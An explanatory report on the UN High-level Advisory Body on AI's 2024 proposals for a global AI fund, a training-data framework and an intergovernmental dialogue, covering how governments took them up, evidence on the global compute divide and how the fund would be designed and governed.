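# The UN expert proposals for a global AI fund, an AI data framework and a dialogue on AI governance

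## What did the UN experts propose, and when?

In September 2024 the United Nations (UN) High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (AI), a group of experts advising the Secretary-General, proposed a global AI fund, a global framework for AI training data, and a regular dialogue between governments on how to govern AI. The fund would collect money and donated resources, such as computing time, to give poorer countries a minimum capacity to use and adapt AI. The data framework would consist of shared definitions, standards and template contracts, which could help a developer in one country obtain training data from another on known terms. In the dialogue, governments would meet twice a year to compare their approaches to regulation, and companies and civil society groups would also take part. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) sets out these proposals and four others.

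Much of the experts' case concerns unequal access to compute, the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Compute is expensive because it comes from specialised chips, often thousands of them in one data centre. Using AI well also takes skills, data and suitable models. The AI divide is the gap between countries that have all these things and those that do not. The experts wrote of putting "a floor under the AI divide", meaning a guaranteed minimum rather than equality. They thought it unrealistic to promise poorer countries compute that even the richest countries and companies struggle to acquire.

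The experts wanted the fund to serve the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that UN members set for 2030 on subjects such as health, education and energy. One of their examples is a fairly small AI model for training farmers in their local language.

### The Advisory Body and its consultations

UN Secretary-General António Guterres included a plan for an expert body on AI in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. He acted on it three years later, as generative AI became popular. According to the UN, he convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) on 26 October 2023 for a 12-month term. He selected 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, which came from member states and a public call.

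The experts came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google, co-chaired the group. Other members included Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister responsible for AI in the United Arab Emirates, Natasha Crampton of Microsoft and Mira Murati, then of OpenAI. All of them served in a personal capacity, so their agreement did not commit their governments or employers to anything.

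The Advisory Body consulted widely despite having little time. It says its members held 18 "deep dives" with more than 500 experts on subjects such as agriculture, standards and intellectual property. They also received over 250 written submissions and took part in more than 40 meetings with governments, UN agencies and other groups. Their calendar for the first half of 2024 included events in Silicon Valley, China, Brussels, Riyadh and Moscow.

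The office of the UN technology envoy also ran a survey on AI risks for the Advisory Body in May 2024, which 348 experts from 68 countries answered. 71% of them were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially worse or more widespread within 18 months. Unequal control and ownership of AI ranked third among 14 possible harms, behind damage to reliable information and the use of AI by states in armed conflict. The organisers invited people from their own networks, and then people whom the first respondents recommended. Half of the respondents were nationals of the UN's Western group of states, and a fifth were Americans. The survey is therefore good evidence of what worried the people around the Advisory Body, but weaker evidence of expert opinion in general. It also covered only risks, so it does not directly support a fund or a data framework.

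The members described their final text as a "majority consensus". They affirmed broad agreement with it, but no member had to endorse every point. The report does not bind any government, because the Advisory Body could only advise. In *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, Guterres gave the recommendations his full support at the launch and urged member states to be bold, though he could not adopt the proposals on their behalf.

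### The date

The Advisory Body released the report in New York on 19 September 2024. Its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), gives that date, as does *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* from IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. Some descriptions date the proposals to May 2026, but no separate UN expert proposal from that month has been found. The fund, data framework and dialogue in those descriptions match the September 2024 recommendations.

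### The case for new arrangements

The experts argued that the world had plenty of documents on AI governance but nothing global. To show this, the Advisory Body counted the governments that had joined each of seven non-UN initiatives dating from 2019 to 2024. These included the Bletchley Declaration, from the first international AI safety summit, and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Seven countries had joined all seven initiatives, while 118, most of them in the global South, had joined none.

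The first of those figures is less informative than it seems, because one of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers and the seven countries are the members of the G7. The figure of 118 is more informative, although the experts left out texts from the UN system, where almost every government has a seat. They excluded two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and the 2021 recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The count measures how many governments were absent from the main forums outside the UN, but not how many had wanted to join.

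Besides this gap in representation, the experts saw a lack of coordination, with a risk that separate initiatives would produce incompatible sets of rules. They also saw a lack of implementation, because governments and companies made commitments that produced few results. A dialogue open to every UN member mainly addresses the gap in representation. The fund addresses the other two, since a country without skills or compute can do little to apply a principle it has endorsed.

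The members preferred a network of light arrangements to a powerful new institution, partly because large international institutions are hard to build. Their terms of reference had invited them to consider an international agency for AI, but they did not recommend such an agency for the time being. They discussed several precedents, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. They also named developments that might change their view: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which usually means AI far beyond human ability.

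### The seven recommendations

The experts designed their recommendations to work together. The fund would channel resources through a network of training centres and help pay for shared stores of data. Governments in the dialogue would discuss the findings of a scientific panel, much as climate negotiators use the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. A small UN office would support all of this.

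Two years later, the proposals have reached very different stages. The panel now exists as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes its first findings. The dialogue now exists as the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), and Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) covers its opening session. The fund has not been confirmed to exist, though Guterres set a $3 billion target for it in a speech covered in UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). Nine months later, allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) still described the fund as something he "has proposed".

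The clearest official response to three of the other recommendations is in the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, the agreement on digital cooperation that member states adopted within days of the report.

| What the Advisory Body proposed | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| **Scientific panel:** independent experts who report every year on AI's capabilities and risks | The Scientific Panel, 40 experts who took up their posts in February 2026 |
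| **Policy dialogue:** meetings of governments and other groups twice a year | The Global Dialogue, first held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 |
| **AI standards exchange:** a register of definitions and technical standards for evaluating AI | A call in the Compact for standards bodies to collaborate, without mention of an exchange |
| **Capacity development network:** linked centres that share trainers, compute and data | Support in the Compact for partnerships on AI skills and compute, without mention of this network |
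| **Global fund for AI:** a pool of money and donated resources for countries that lack the means to use AI | A proposal, with a target of $3 billion |
| **Global AI data framework:** common principles, standards and model agreements for training data | A request in the Compact for a working group on data governance in general |
| **AI office:** a small team in the UN Secretariat to support the other six | The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which covers more than AI |

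### What governments took up in the Global Digital Compact

Member states adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. This was three days after the final report, too soon for governments to have built their text on it. But they already knew the direction of the experts' thinking, because the Advisory Body had published an interim report in December 2023 and briefed member states in January, March and April 2024. The Compact is therefore better evidence of which ideas governments could already accept than of the final report's influence.

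Governments accepted the panel and the dialogue most fully. In the Compact, they committed to establishing both within the UN and left the detailed rules to later negotiations. These took almost a year, and the General Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August 2025, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. A draft of the terms, the UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), shows that the negotiators excluded military AI from the work of both bodies. The experts, by contrast, had devoted several consultations to peace and security. The Compact also doesn't commit governments to meeting twice a year, and it leaves out the experts' wording about governments voluntarily sharing news of serious AI incidents.

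On the fund, governments only requested a study. They asked Secretary-General Guterres to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity, and to take the experts' recommendation of a fund into account. Governments could decline any option or choose not to contribute, and Guterres did not have to propose a fund. He delivered his report (the financing report) in July 2025. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *Publications* lists it with five background documents, including an overview of announcements about AI capacity-building finance between 2020 and 2025.

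Governments responded more loosely to the proposed data framework. They asked the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body that reviews technology policy, to set up a working group on data governance. The group covers all kinds of data as they relate to development, of which AI training data is only a part, and its subjects include cross-border data flows and the sharing of benefits. The experts had instead suggested that a body such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) start the process and that the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) contribute. The substance overlaps somewhat, because governments also promised in the Compact to develop common data definitions and standards by 2030. They encouraged the working group to report by the General Assembly's eighty-first session, which opened in September 2026.

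The experts wanted a small AI team close to the Secretary-General, but governments asked for a proposal for an office covering all digital cooperation, based on the existing technology envoy's office. The resulting Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies is now operating, but Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI* reported that it had secured only a handful of posts and relied heavily on voluntary funding. Some of its work resembles the training the experts hoped to organise through their network. The programme in the office's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026* included the launch of a planning tool that guides governments through writing and costing a national AI strategy, with Lesotho as the first user.

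The Compact thus left out the fund itself, a framework specific to training data, the standards exchange and the capacity network. Governments generally agreed to new places for research and discussion but put off the parts that would require money or common rules for data. The experts saw these as belonging together, and expected the dialogue to help states update their regulation when the UN combined it with support for building capacity.

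Member states have scheduled a high-level review of the Compact for the General Assembly's eighty-second session, which begins in 2027. They will go into it divided over the UN's role in AI. In November 2026, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

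## How large is the gap between countries that the fund is meant to narrow?

Researchers have measured the AI divide most closely in compute. The United States and China together have between 82% and 90% of the world's total, according to the two main estimates of where it is located. Researchers know much less about how far behind the poorest countries are, even though the fund is meant for them. There is also less evidence on data, talent and everyday use, because these are harder to count than chips.

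### Compute

The most prominent recent figures come from the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). It reports that in 2025 the United States hosted 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China hosted 15%, and all other countries together hosted 10%. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) combined the American and Chinese shares, reporting that two countries hold "roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems".

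The underlying data are older and narrower than this suggests. The Panel took its shares from *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, an April 2025 study by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues. They searched company announcements and existing lists for AI supercomputers, meaning large groups of AI chips on a single site, and included any system that, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading one. Their country shares are based on 470 systems, and their data end in March 2025.

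The wording became stronger at each step. Pilz and colleagues described the systems they had found, which they estimated made up only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The Panel wrote of the 500 "largest-known" clusters in one chapter, but of "the world's top 500 AI supercomputers" in its summary. The Next Web described them as the compute that trains the most capable systems. Yet the data set includes only about half of the machines used for the 25 largest training runs in the database that the researchers used.

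Pilz and colleagues checked the distribution between countries against other data and consider it broadly representative despite the low coverage. They are less sure about China, whose share in their data rose to about 40% in early 2022 and then fell. They could not tell whether this really happened or they had missed systems. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound, since the data include only verified systems and China's infrastructure is opaque.

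A newer estimate depends less on what companies choose to announce. Epoch AI, a research institute whose staff worked on the 2025 study, used customs records to work out where AI chips have gone since 2022. Its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the compute in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries, compared with 10% in the older data. The two methods count different things, so the difference doesn't prove that compute has spread.

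Smuggling makes China's share of compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimated the amount smuggled using allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and evidence of sales inside China. Its median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median figure would be about a third of all China's compute.

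The shares differ again when counted by owner rather than location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71%. But customers in other countries can rent many of these chips over the internet, so the amount of compute a poor country can afford to rent may matter more than the amount on its territory. None of these shares measures how much a country can afford to rent.

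The shares also describe the gap between the United States and China and all other countries, including France and Japan. The figures from Pilz and colleagues imply that the European Union alone had nearly half of the 10% outside those two countries. They show little about countries such as Chad or Nepal, except that very little was left for them.

According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), global AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022 and has reached the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips. If that pace has held, the world now has about eight times as much compute as when Pilz and colleagues stopped counting, so a country whose small stock of chips stays the same falls further behind every year.

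### Models, data, talent and use

The development of AI models, like compute, is concentrated in a few countries. The United Nations Scientific Panel counted 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. Private companies produced 91% of these models. The chip supply chain is even more concentrated, with one company holding at least 80% of the world market in each of several steps, including the design of AI chips (Nvidia), the making of the most advanced chips (TSMC in Taiwan) and the machines for printing them (ASML in the Netherlands).

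The best evidence on the data gap is about languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI models for only a small fraction of them. The Panel cites an estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations needed for AI systems to include them. This suggests that a good part of the language gap comes from a lack of investment rather than a lack of speakers or texts. The gap also affects safety, because models are more likely to produce unsafe answers in languages with little training data than in English.

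The evidence on talent is weaker. The Panel wrote that engineering talent is concentrated in a handful of firms and countries, but it did not give national shares for talent as it did for compute. A count of engineers by country would also be hard to interpret, because many train in one country and work in another.

The Panel reported that over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and that adoption is far lower in the global South than in the North. A quarter of the world's population is still offline and couldn't use an online chatbot even if chips were plentiful.

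The Panel also warned that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. Economists have studied large firms and formal jobs in advanced economies far more than the small farms and informal businesses where many of the world's poor work. So researchers have the least evidence about the countries the fund would serve first.

### What the experts knew in 2024

The Advisory Body had less evidence when it proposed the fund. Its most striking figure was that none of the world's top 100 high-performance computing clusters was in a developing country. The experts called this a rough proxy. Scientists built many such clusters for work like weather forecasting, and the best-known ranking, the Top500, depends on owners volunteering their data.

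The figure is also hard to reconcile with China's position. Pilz and colleagues rank a Chinese machine, Sunway OceanLight, as the world's leading AI supercomputer in mid-2021. The Advisory Body's claim can therefore be true only if China does not count as a developing country or if its largest machines were missing from the list. For the poorest countries the claim is probably correct, and the later data do not contradict it.

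The experts also had a separate survey from August 2024, three months after the one on AI risks. Over 120 experts from 38 countries took part, and about 70 of them rated barriers on a five-point scale. Infrastructure averaged 4.46 and compute 4.44.

With about 70 answers, a difference of 0.02 amounts to one or two people changing their rating by a single point, so the survey can't show whether infrastructure or compute is the bigger obstacle. It does show that the respondents considered both serious. But there is no register of AI experts from which to draw a random sample, so nobody can say how closely these respondents represent the field. The ratings are also opinions, and a high score doesn't show that removing the obstacle would help.

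### Five tiers of AI maturity

UN Secretary-General Guterres's financing report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), divides countries into five tiers to describe the gap so that donors could act on it. The tiers differ in compute, access to data, skilled workers, international collaboration, national strategy and the size of the digital economy.

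| Tier | Typical situation | What moves a country up |
|---|---|---|
| **0: AI nascent** | Usually no AI strategy, or no plan for carrying one out; unreliable internet and electricity; very few specialists or usable data sets | A minimum of compute, data and skills; the ability to reuse existing models; a phased national plan; a national AI centre; international support |
| **1: AI experimenters** | Often a strategy; basic compute in universities or government; pilot projects in health, education or farming | More compute; a choice of priority sectors; projects that prove their value there; stronger data governance |
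| **2: AI ready** | Mid-sized national data centres; some start-ups; a strategy that the government is carrying out | Larger compute and data infrastructure; money for growing companies; legal protection against problems such as discrimination |
| **3: AI-enabled** | Wide use in business and public services; stable electricity; access to advanced cloud systems | The ability to train large models; advanced hardware; frontier research; a role in setting international standards |
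| **4: AI developers** | Their own large general-purpose models, leading research and substantial domestic compute | Nothing further, as this is the top tier |

The fund would concentrate on tier 0 and, where appropriate, tier 1. Guterres expected the countries in these tiers to be mostly least developed countries (a UN category for the poorest states), landlocked developing countries and small island states, three groups that together include 92 UN members. In his report, he didn't assign individual countries to tiers or give numerical thresholds, so two officials could reasonably disagree about whether a country with a good university but frequent power cuts belongs in tier 0 or tier 1. Their disagreement would matter if a country's tier determined whether it could apply for money.

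One rough measure of the gap is whether a country has a national AI strategy. The United Nations financing report, using Stanford data, found that 59% of member states and 84% of the least developed countries had no AI strategy in 2024. Guterres noted that many governments with a strategy still lack a clear plan for carrying it out.

The task looks more manageable when measured by tiers than by shares of compute, because a country can leave tier 0 without training a large model or owning a large data centre. For tiers 0 and 1, Guterres thought the most practical start might be a small amount of local compute combined with rented cloud services. He expected the minimum to be similar in scale in most countries at first, although it would vary with population, national income and political commitment.

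### Estimates of need and the money already announced

Guterres did not estimate how much all countries need in total. He estimated that an initial $1 billion to $3 billion could help a group of countries move from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years, and help some of them towards tier 2, but he did not say how many countries would be in the group. If all 92 vulnerable states shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million. That could pay for training, cloud services and a modest computing centre, but probably not for much new electricity supply.

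The proposed $3 billion is tiny beside private spending. The hardware in xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer in March 2025, cost about $7 billion, according to Pilz and colleagues. Five large American technology companies were investing at a rate of about $650 billion a year in early 2026, according to the Scientific Panel, which amounts to $3 billion in less than two days. A fund of this size could not noticeably change how compute is shared among countries, so it has to be judged on whether poor countries can do more with AI than before.

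Others have announced much larger sums. The United Nations financing report gives two examples from early 2025. A summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund for the continent, and the European Union launched €200 billion of investment in AI. The report's main text gives no total for the announcements made between 2020 and 2025.

Adding up such announcements would be misleading. The European money is mainly for a region that already has much of the compute outside the United States and China. The African fund would go to countries that the UN fund is meant to help, and at $60 billion it would be 20 times the upper end of the range for the UN fund. If all of that money materialised, the case for a separate global fund would be much weaker in Africa.

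Guterres doubted that the gap would narrow by itself. He wrote that many plans were still preliminary and that several had no clear source of money. Even if the African fund reached all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, including 10 of the least developed countries, might still have no support. His best argument for a global fund is that existing plans would miss these countries.

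But Guterres also warned that the growing number of initiatives could lead to duplicated administration and competition between funds. A new fund could worsen both problems, so he paired it with a platform where donors would coordinate their plans.

### Is compute the main obstacle?

A large gap does not by itself show that a fund would narrow it. Extra compute may go unused if a country lacks reliable electricity or people who can use AI. Guterres described tier 0 countries as short of almost everything at once. A local data centre needs steady electricity, while renting compute avoids much of that problem but requires a good connection. Either way, the places where people will use AI need power and connectivity first.

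Recent research supports this order more clearly for skills and institutions than for electricity. The United Nations Scientific Panel describes a chain from technology to access, adoption, wider diffusion and finally economic results. Compute and cloud services provide access, but adoption also takes skills, good data and changes in how people work. Where these were missing, access has produced limited, uneven or even harmful results.

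In one of the Panel's examples, AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. It worked in combination with an existing care network that made sure patients received treatment. Without access to a clinic, patients would have benefited little from a more accurate model or a faster computer.

A randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye in 2025 shows that good access to AI does not guarantee better learning. Students with an ordinary AI chat interface did 48% better in mathematics practice than students without AI, but worse on a later test. Another group used a tutoring system that gave hints and step-by-step guidance. Their practice results rose by 127%, and their later test results suffered less. Both groups had AI, so the difference came from the tool's design. However, the experiment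 covered only one subject in one middle-income country, and it provides no direct evidence about places where schools have no internet.

Teachers often lack preparation for using AI. The Panel reports that about a third of teachers used AI in 2024, and roughly 40% had received training in it. Those who didn't use it most often gave a lack of knowledge and skills as the reason. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, made a similar point in a United Nations (2026) press release: "The benefits land where institutions, skills and data already exist."

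Compute still matters, because local developers need some of it to adapt a model to their own language or test it on local data. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make this work cheaper, let sensitive data stay in the country, and can't be withdrawn by their makers. Compute matters even more to governments that want to influence how AI develops. The Panel warned that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access but lose practical control over standards and safeguards.

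Anyone designing a fund faces a dilemma. Foreign cloud services are often the quickest way to reach countries with weak power grids, but buying them sends money to the companies that already dominate. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* criticises the UN's wider approach to AI for reinforcing concentration. Local data centres would give countries more control, but they cost more at the start and need electricity that many tier 0 countries lack.

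The Panel was cautious about whether a fund would narrow the gap, writing only that financing from many sources, including the proposed global fund, "may help". None of the studies above compares spending on compute with spending the same amount on power lines, internet access or teacher training, so they can't show what a fund should buy first. They do suggest that the money would achieve most in countries that already have fairly reliable electricity and internet but few skilled people, little local data and not enough compute to experiment. Where electricity and internet are missing, $33 million for AI would probably do less good than the same money spent on providing them.

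## How would the global AI fund work?

Members of the Advisory Body wanted the fund to pay for skills, data and compute together, because they thought compute had no value without the other two. Donors would give money or other resources to the fund, and a board would decide who received them. Regional centres would deliver much of the support to researchers, start-ups and public bodies, and the fund would assess the results.

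The fund was mainly meant to help countries that could not get these things any other way. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI also hoped that joint projects would build habits of cooperation and ease geopolitical competition. Countries with different rules would have a reason to agree on common templates for governing data and models. The experts gave no evidence that a fund would ease competition between major powers, and acknowledged that such competition was already working against scientific collaboration.

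The experts described the fund in less than three pages, so their proposal lacks many practical details. UN Secretary-General Guterres supplied some of these in his financing report ten months later and changed parts of the design.

### From donor to user

The experts expected governments and private donors to contribute to the fund. In-kind contributions could be computing time, training programmes, AI models or prepared data sets. The fund would pool these and offer them for less than the market price, so users might still have to pay.

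Donated computing time is harder to pool than money. An hour on one company's chips may be of little use to a team whose software runs on another's, and donors may offer only hours that no paying customer wants. Someone would also have to decide what the donated time is worth, since a company could value its spare capacity at the full list price. The experts did not propose a method for this.

In the United Nations financing report, Guterres proposed a fund to pool money and a separate service to match in-kind contributions with the countries that need them. Companies could supply services at cost or below market rates in return for "access to emerging markets and talent pools". A country would have to ask for the help, and the help would have to fit its national AI strategy. Most of the least developed countries had no such strategy in 2024, so many of them would need help writing one before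 they could use the service as intended.

Guterres proposed that applicants for cash grants set out their goals, activities and budget. Independent technical panels would assess the plans, and a steering committee would guide the decisions. He thought ordinary grants would suit tier 0 countries, because a predictable sum lets them plan ahead. The fund could also release money in stages as a country reaches agreed targets, such as training a certain number of specialists. This would reward results, but a country that missed a target could have to end its project if it had no other money.

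The experts' example of a model for farmers shows how the fund's parts could work together. Suppose a university team wants to build a model that advises farmers in a language commercial chatbots handle badly. The team applies to the nearest regional centre, which provides a trainer and time on a shared computer. The team then trains an existing open model further on local material. A grant pays farming experts and native speakers to collect that material and check the model's answers. The team tests the model with a small group of farmers before releasing it. It also pays the centre a modest fee towards the computer's upkeep.

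Many people could use such a model. Smallholders make up 84% of the world's farming households and produce 30% of its food, according to the United Nations Scientific Panel. But a farmer with no phone signal or no money for better seed would gain little from good advice.

The fund would also have to find out whether the adviser helped. The experts wanted the fund to have its own independent way to monitor impact. Guterres also proposed a yearly public report, independent evaluations while projects are still running, and open data. Evaluators would look first at changes in AI capability and use, and then at the effects on development. They could easily count the farmers who use the adviser, but it would be much harder to show that it raised their harvests, which also depend on rain and seed. To do that, they would need to compare users with similar farmers who did not have the adviser.

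Guterres wrote that over 87% of graduates of a German training programme for policymakers had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months, and took this to show that help other than money is effective. Such figures can easily mislead, because several officials from one government could all be counting the same strategy. He also gave no comparison with governments whose officials had not taken the course, some of which would have produced a strategy anyway.

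### What the fund would pay for

The experts listed five kinds of spending but did not say how much of the money each should get.

- **Shared computing:** Developers could use the fund's machines to train or fine-tune models if their own country had too little compute and they could not afford to buy it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of new data, as the team in the farming example does. It usually takes far less compute than building a model from nothing.
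- **Sandboxes and testing tools:** A sandbox is a controlled setting where developers can try out a system before releasing it. For the farming adviser, a useful test would be several hundred questions from local farmers with answers that agronomists had checked, including questions where a wrong answer could ruin a crop.
- **Governance, safety and interoperability tools:** The experts suggested a ready-made set of safety and security tests, so that small developers would not each have to write their own. One test might check whether a model helps with mobile money fraud in East African languages, a type of misuse that the Scientific Panel thought existing safeguards might miss. Interoperability tools would let a team move its model from one supplier's computers to another's.
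- **Data sets and research on combining them:** The fund would pay for high-quality data where companies have no commercial reason to collect it. For example, researchers could combine records of disease with weather data from many countries to study how climate change affects health. They would have to do this without exposing patients' private information.
- **A library of models and data sets:** Once one country had built its farming adviser, a team in a neighbouring country could download it and adapt it to other crops. The UN already has some collections of AI projects, including one at UNESCO, so a new library could duplicate them unless it offered models and data that people can actually reuse.

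Later work by the Scientific Panel strengthens the case for testing tools and data. In November 2026 the Panel published a short brief on AI capacity. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises the Panel's evidence that models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages. Test sets made with native speakers would let a government find such problems for itself. Boechat (2026) reported in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* that the Panel advised testing models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services.

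The Panel also found that data and its governance have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). A good collection of photographs of diseased crops can help train many models over several years, while an hour of computing time can be used only once. This suggests the fund should spend a large part of its money on data, even though the shortage of compute is more visible.

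None of the five kinds of spending would cover reliable electricity or internet access, although the experts supported calls to invest in both. Governments or development banks would have to pay for them. General training in AI is also not on the list. The experts left most of it to the network of regional centres, which the fund would help to finance.

### The network of regional centres

The experts wanted their "capacity development network" to have at least one or two centres in each region of the world. The centres would train public officials in AI governance and offer online courses to students, researchers and entrepreneurs. Promising people could also do fellowships at a university or technology company.

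Each centre could specialise. One might run a large computer, while another might lead research on using private data safely. The experts compared the network to a "distributed-CERN", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, where countries share machines that few could afford alone. The AI centres would instead be spread over many countries. The experts wanted these centres to help national centres grow rather than draw talent and equipment away from them.

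The experts suggested that some of the first centres could come from a Swiss initiative called the International Computation and AI Network and from two existing centres of expertise in the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments working together on AI. The proposed UN AI office would connect the centres and help arrange access to compute.

Some of that compute might come from existing machines. Owners often build large scientific computers for peak demand, which leaves them partly idle at other times. But the machines differ in hardware, many lack the right chips for AI, and weather forecasters need priority on some of them. Spare hours would suit a training job that can pause and resume much better than a public service that has to answer farmers' questions at any time of day.

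Sharing AI chips would let one regional centre support many projects, but large projects could displace small ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a centre owns 1,000 chips and keeps them busy 80% of the time. That gives about 7 million chip-hours a year (a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour). If an average fine-tuning project takes 20,000 chip-hours, the centre could support about 350 projects a year. If one team wanted 2 million chip-hours to train a larger model, that would displace 100 of the smaller projects. Any centre would have to choose between many small projects and a few large ones, and the experts did not say who would make that choice.

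Guterres revived the idea of a network more cautiously, inviting governments to create "centres for exchange and cooperation" and offer them to a UN-supported network. Universities, companies and governments could supply the centres with resources in kind. The name of the later Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building closely follows this wording. It is unclear how much compute, if any, its centres can lend. A network that mainly offers courses would still be useful, but it could not provide the shared computing that the experts listed first.

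### Who would control the money

The experts wanted an "independent governance structure" for the fund. They did not define the phrase but described a board with members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. This implies that neither the General Assembly nor the Secretary-General would approve individual grants. The UN's AI office could support the fund where necessary.

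Looking beyond the UN's existing funds made practical sense because some of them, such as the Joint SDG Fund, have little expertise in AI and struggle to raise money from companies. They also do not always pay organisations outside the UN system, so a national university might be unable to receive a grant directly.

The fund would be independent of the UN, but not necessarily of its donors. A company that donates computing time could also sit on the board and vote on whether users should build on the company's systems. The experts asked for independent oversight and arrangements that would inspire trust, but proposed no rule on conflicts of interest. They also did not say how many seats each group would have, who would choose the members or whether countries receiving help would be guaranteed a seat.

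Guterres proposed a structure closer to that of existing UN trust funds. An administrative agent, which holds the money and accounts for it, would run the fund day to day, guided by a steering committee.

| Question | Advisory Body (2024) | Guterres (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who guides the main decisions?** | A board drawn from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies | A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and others, including representatives of those receiving help |
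| **How do experts take part?** | They give scientific advice, for example through the Scientific Panel | Independent technical panels assess proposed investments |
| **What say does civil society have?** | Seats on the board | A voice in an advisory group, which also serves smaller donors |
| **Who handles in-kind contributions?** | The fund | A separate matching service |
| **How long would the fund last?** | The experts set no end date | A limited time, with clear goals and a plan for closing |

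Guterres's version gives donors more power, which may make them more willing to contribute. It also protects recipients better by giving them representatives on the committee. He wanted the advisory group to work without "undue preponderance of commercial interests", a safeguard that the experts' plan lacks, but he didn't explain how to recognise undue influence or what would happen if someone found it.

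His transparency plans are also incomplete. He wanted contributions and decisions to be public, but financial reports would show only the fund's overall spending. An outsider might learn that the fund had supported a farming project, but not whether it cost twice as much as a similar project elsewhere.

Guterres also left the fund's structure open. Elsewhere in the same report, he suggested adapting the model of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Under that model, groups in each country would draw up plans with the national authorities, and a balanced board would oversee the grants. He also suggested that development banks might help govern and operate the fund. Who would control the money depends on which of these options governments choose.

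The experts' idea that the fund take advice from the Scientific Panel would also need a decision. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* describes the panel's planned work as consultations, short briefs and an annual report for the next Global Dialogue in May 2027. Advising a fund is not among these tasks.

### What $3 billion would buy

The experts described the fund as "relatively modest" and did not want it to guarantee access to advanced compute. They envisioned a minimum of shared infrastructure for training small and medium-sized models, so that people in each region could understand what AI could do for development, adapt models to local needs and take part in international projects. They added that the answer "may not always be more compute", and that better ways of connecting skilled people, data and existing machines might help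 more.

One figure in their report shows why they set this limit. They knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on a single three-month training run for a large language model. At that price, a $3 billion fund would pay for about 43 runs and nothing else, and a $1 billion fund, the lower end of Guterres's range, would pay for about 14.

An equal share for each vulnerable state would be about $33 million, less than half the cost of one training run. At about $770,000 a day, the money would run out after roughly six weeks, leaving the country with an unfinished model and no budget for data or staff.

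This was one company's bill, and the experts did not name the company or the model. Chip rental prices vary, and a small model costs far less to train. The example therefore shows only that the fund could not give every country its own large model.

The experts added that owning the chips would have cost the company many times less than renting them. This can hold only if the owner keeps using the chips for other work instead of leaving them idle after three months. A shared centre with many users could keep its machines busy, which a single start-up usually cannot. So the example also supports buying machines for shared regional centres, if the centres have reliable electricity and maintenance staff.

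The Scientific Panel later said countries could spend less by using existing AI systems, adapting openly available models or building narrower ones for particular tasks. According to Xinhua, the Panel found that open models, rented compute and carefully chosen local data are enough to adapt a language model at modest cost. A fund of $1 billion to $3 billion could support many such projects, but neither the experts nor Guterres estimated how many, so donors have no target for judging whether the fund is large enough.

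### Would donated compute deepen dependence?

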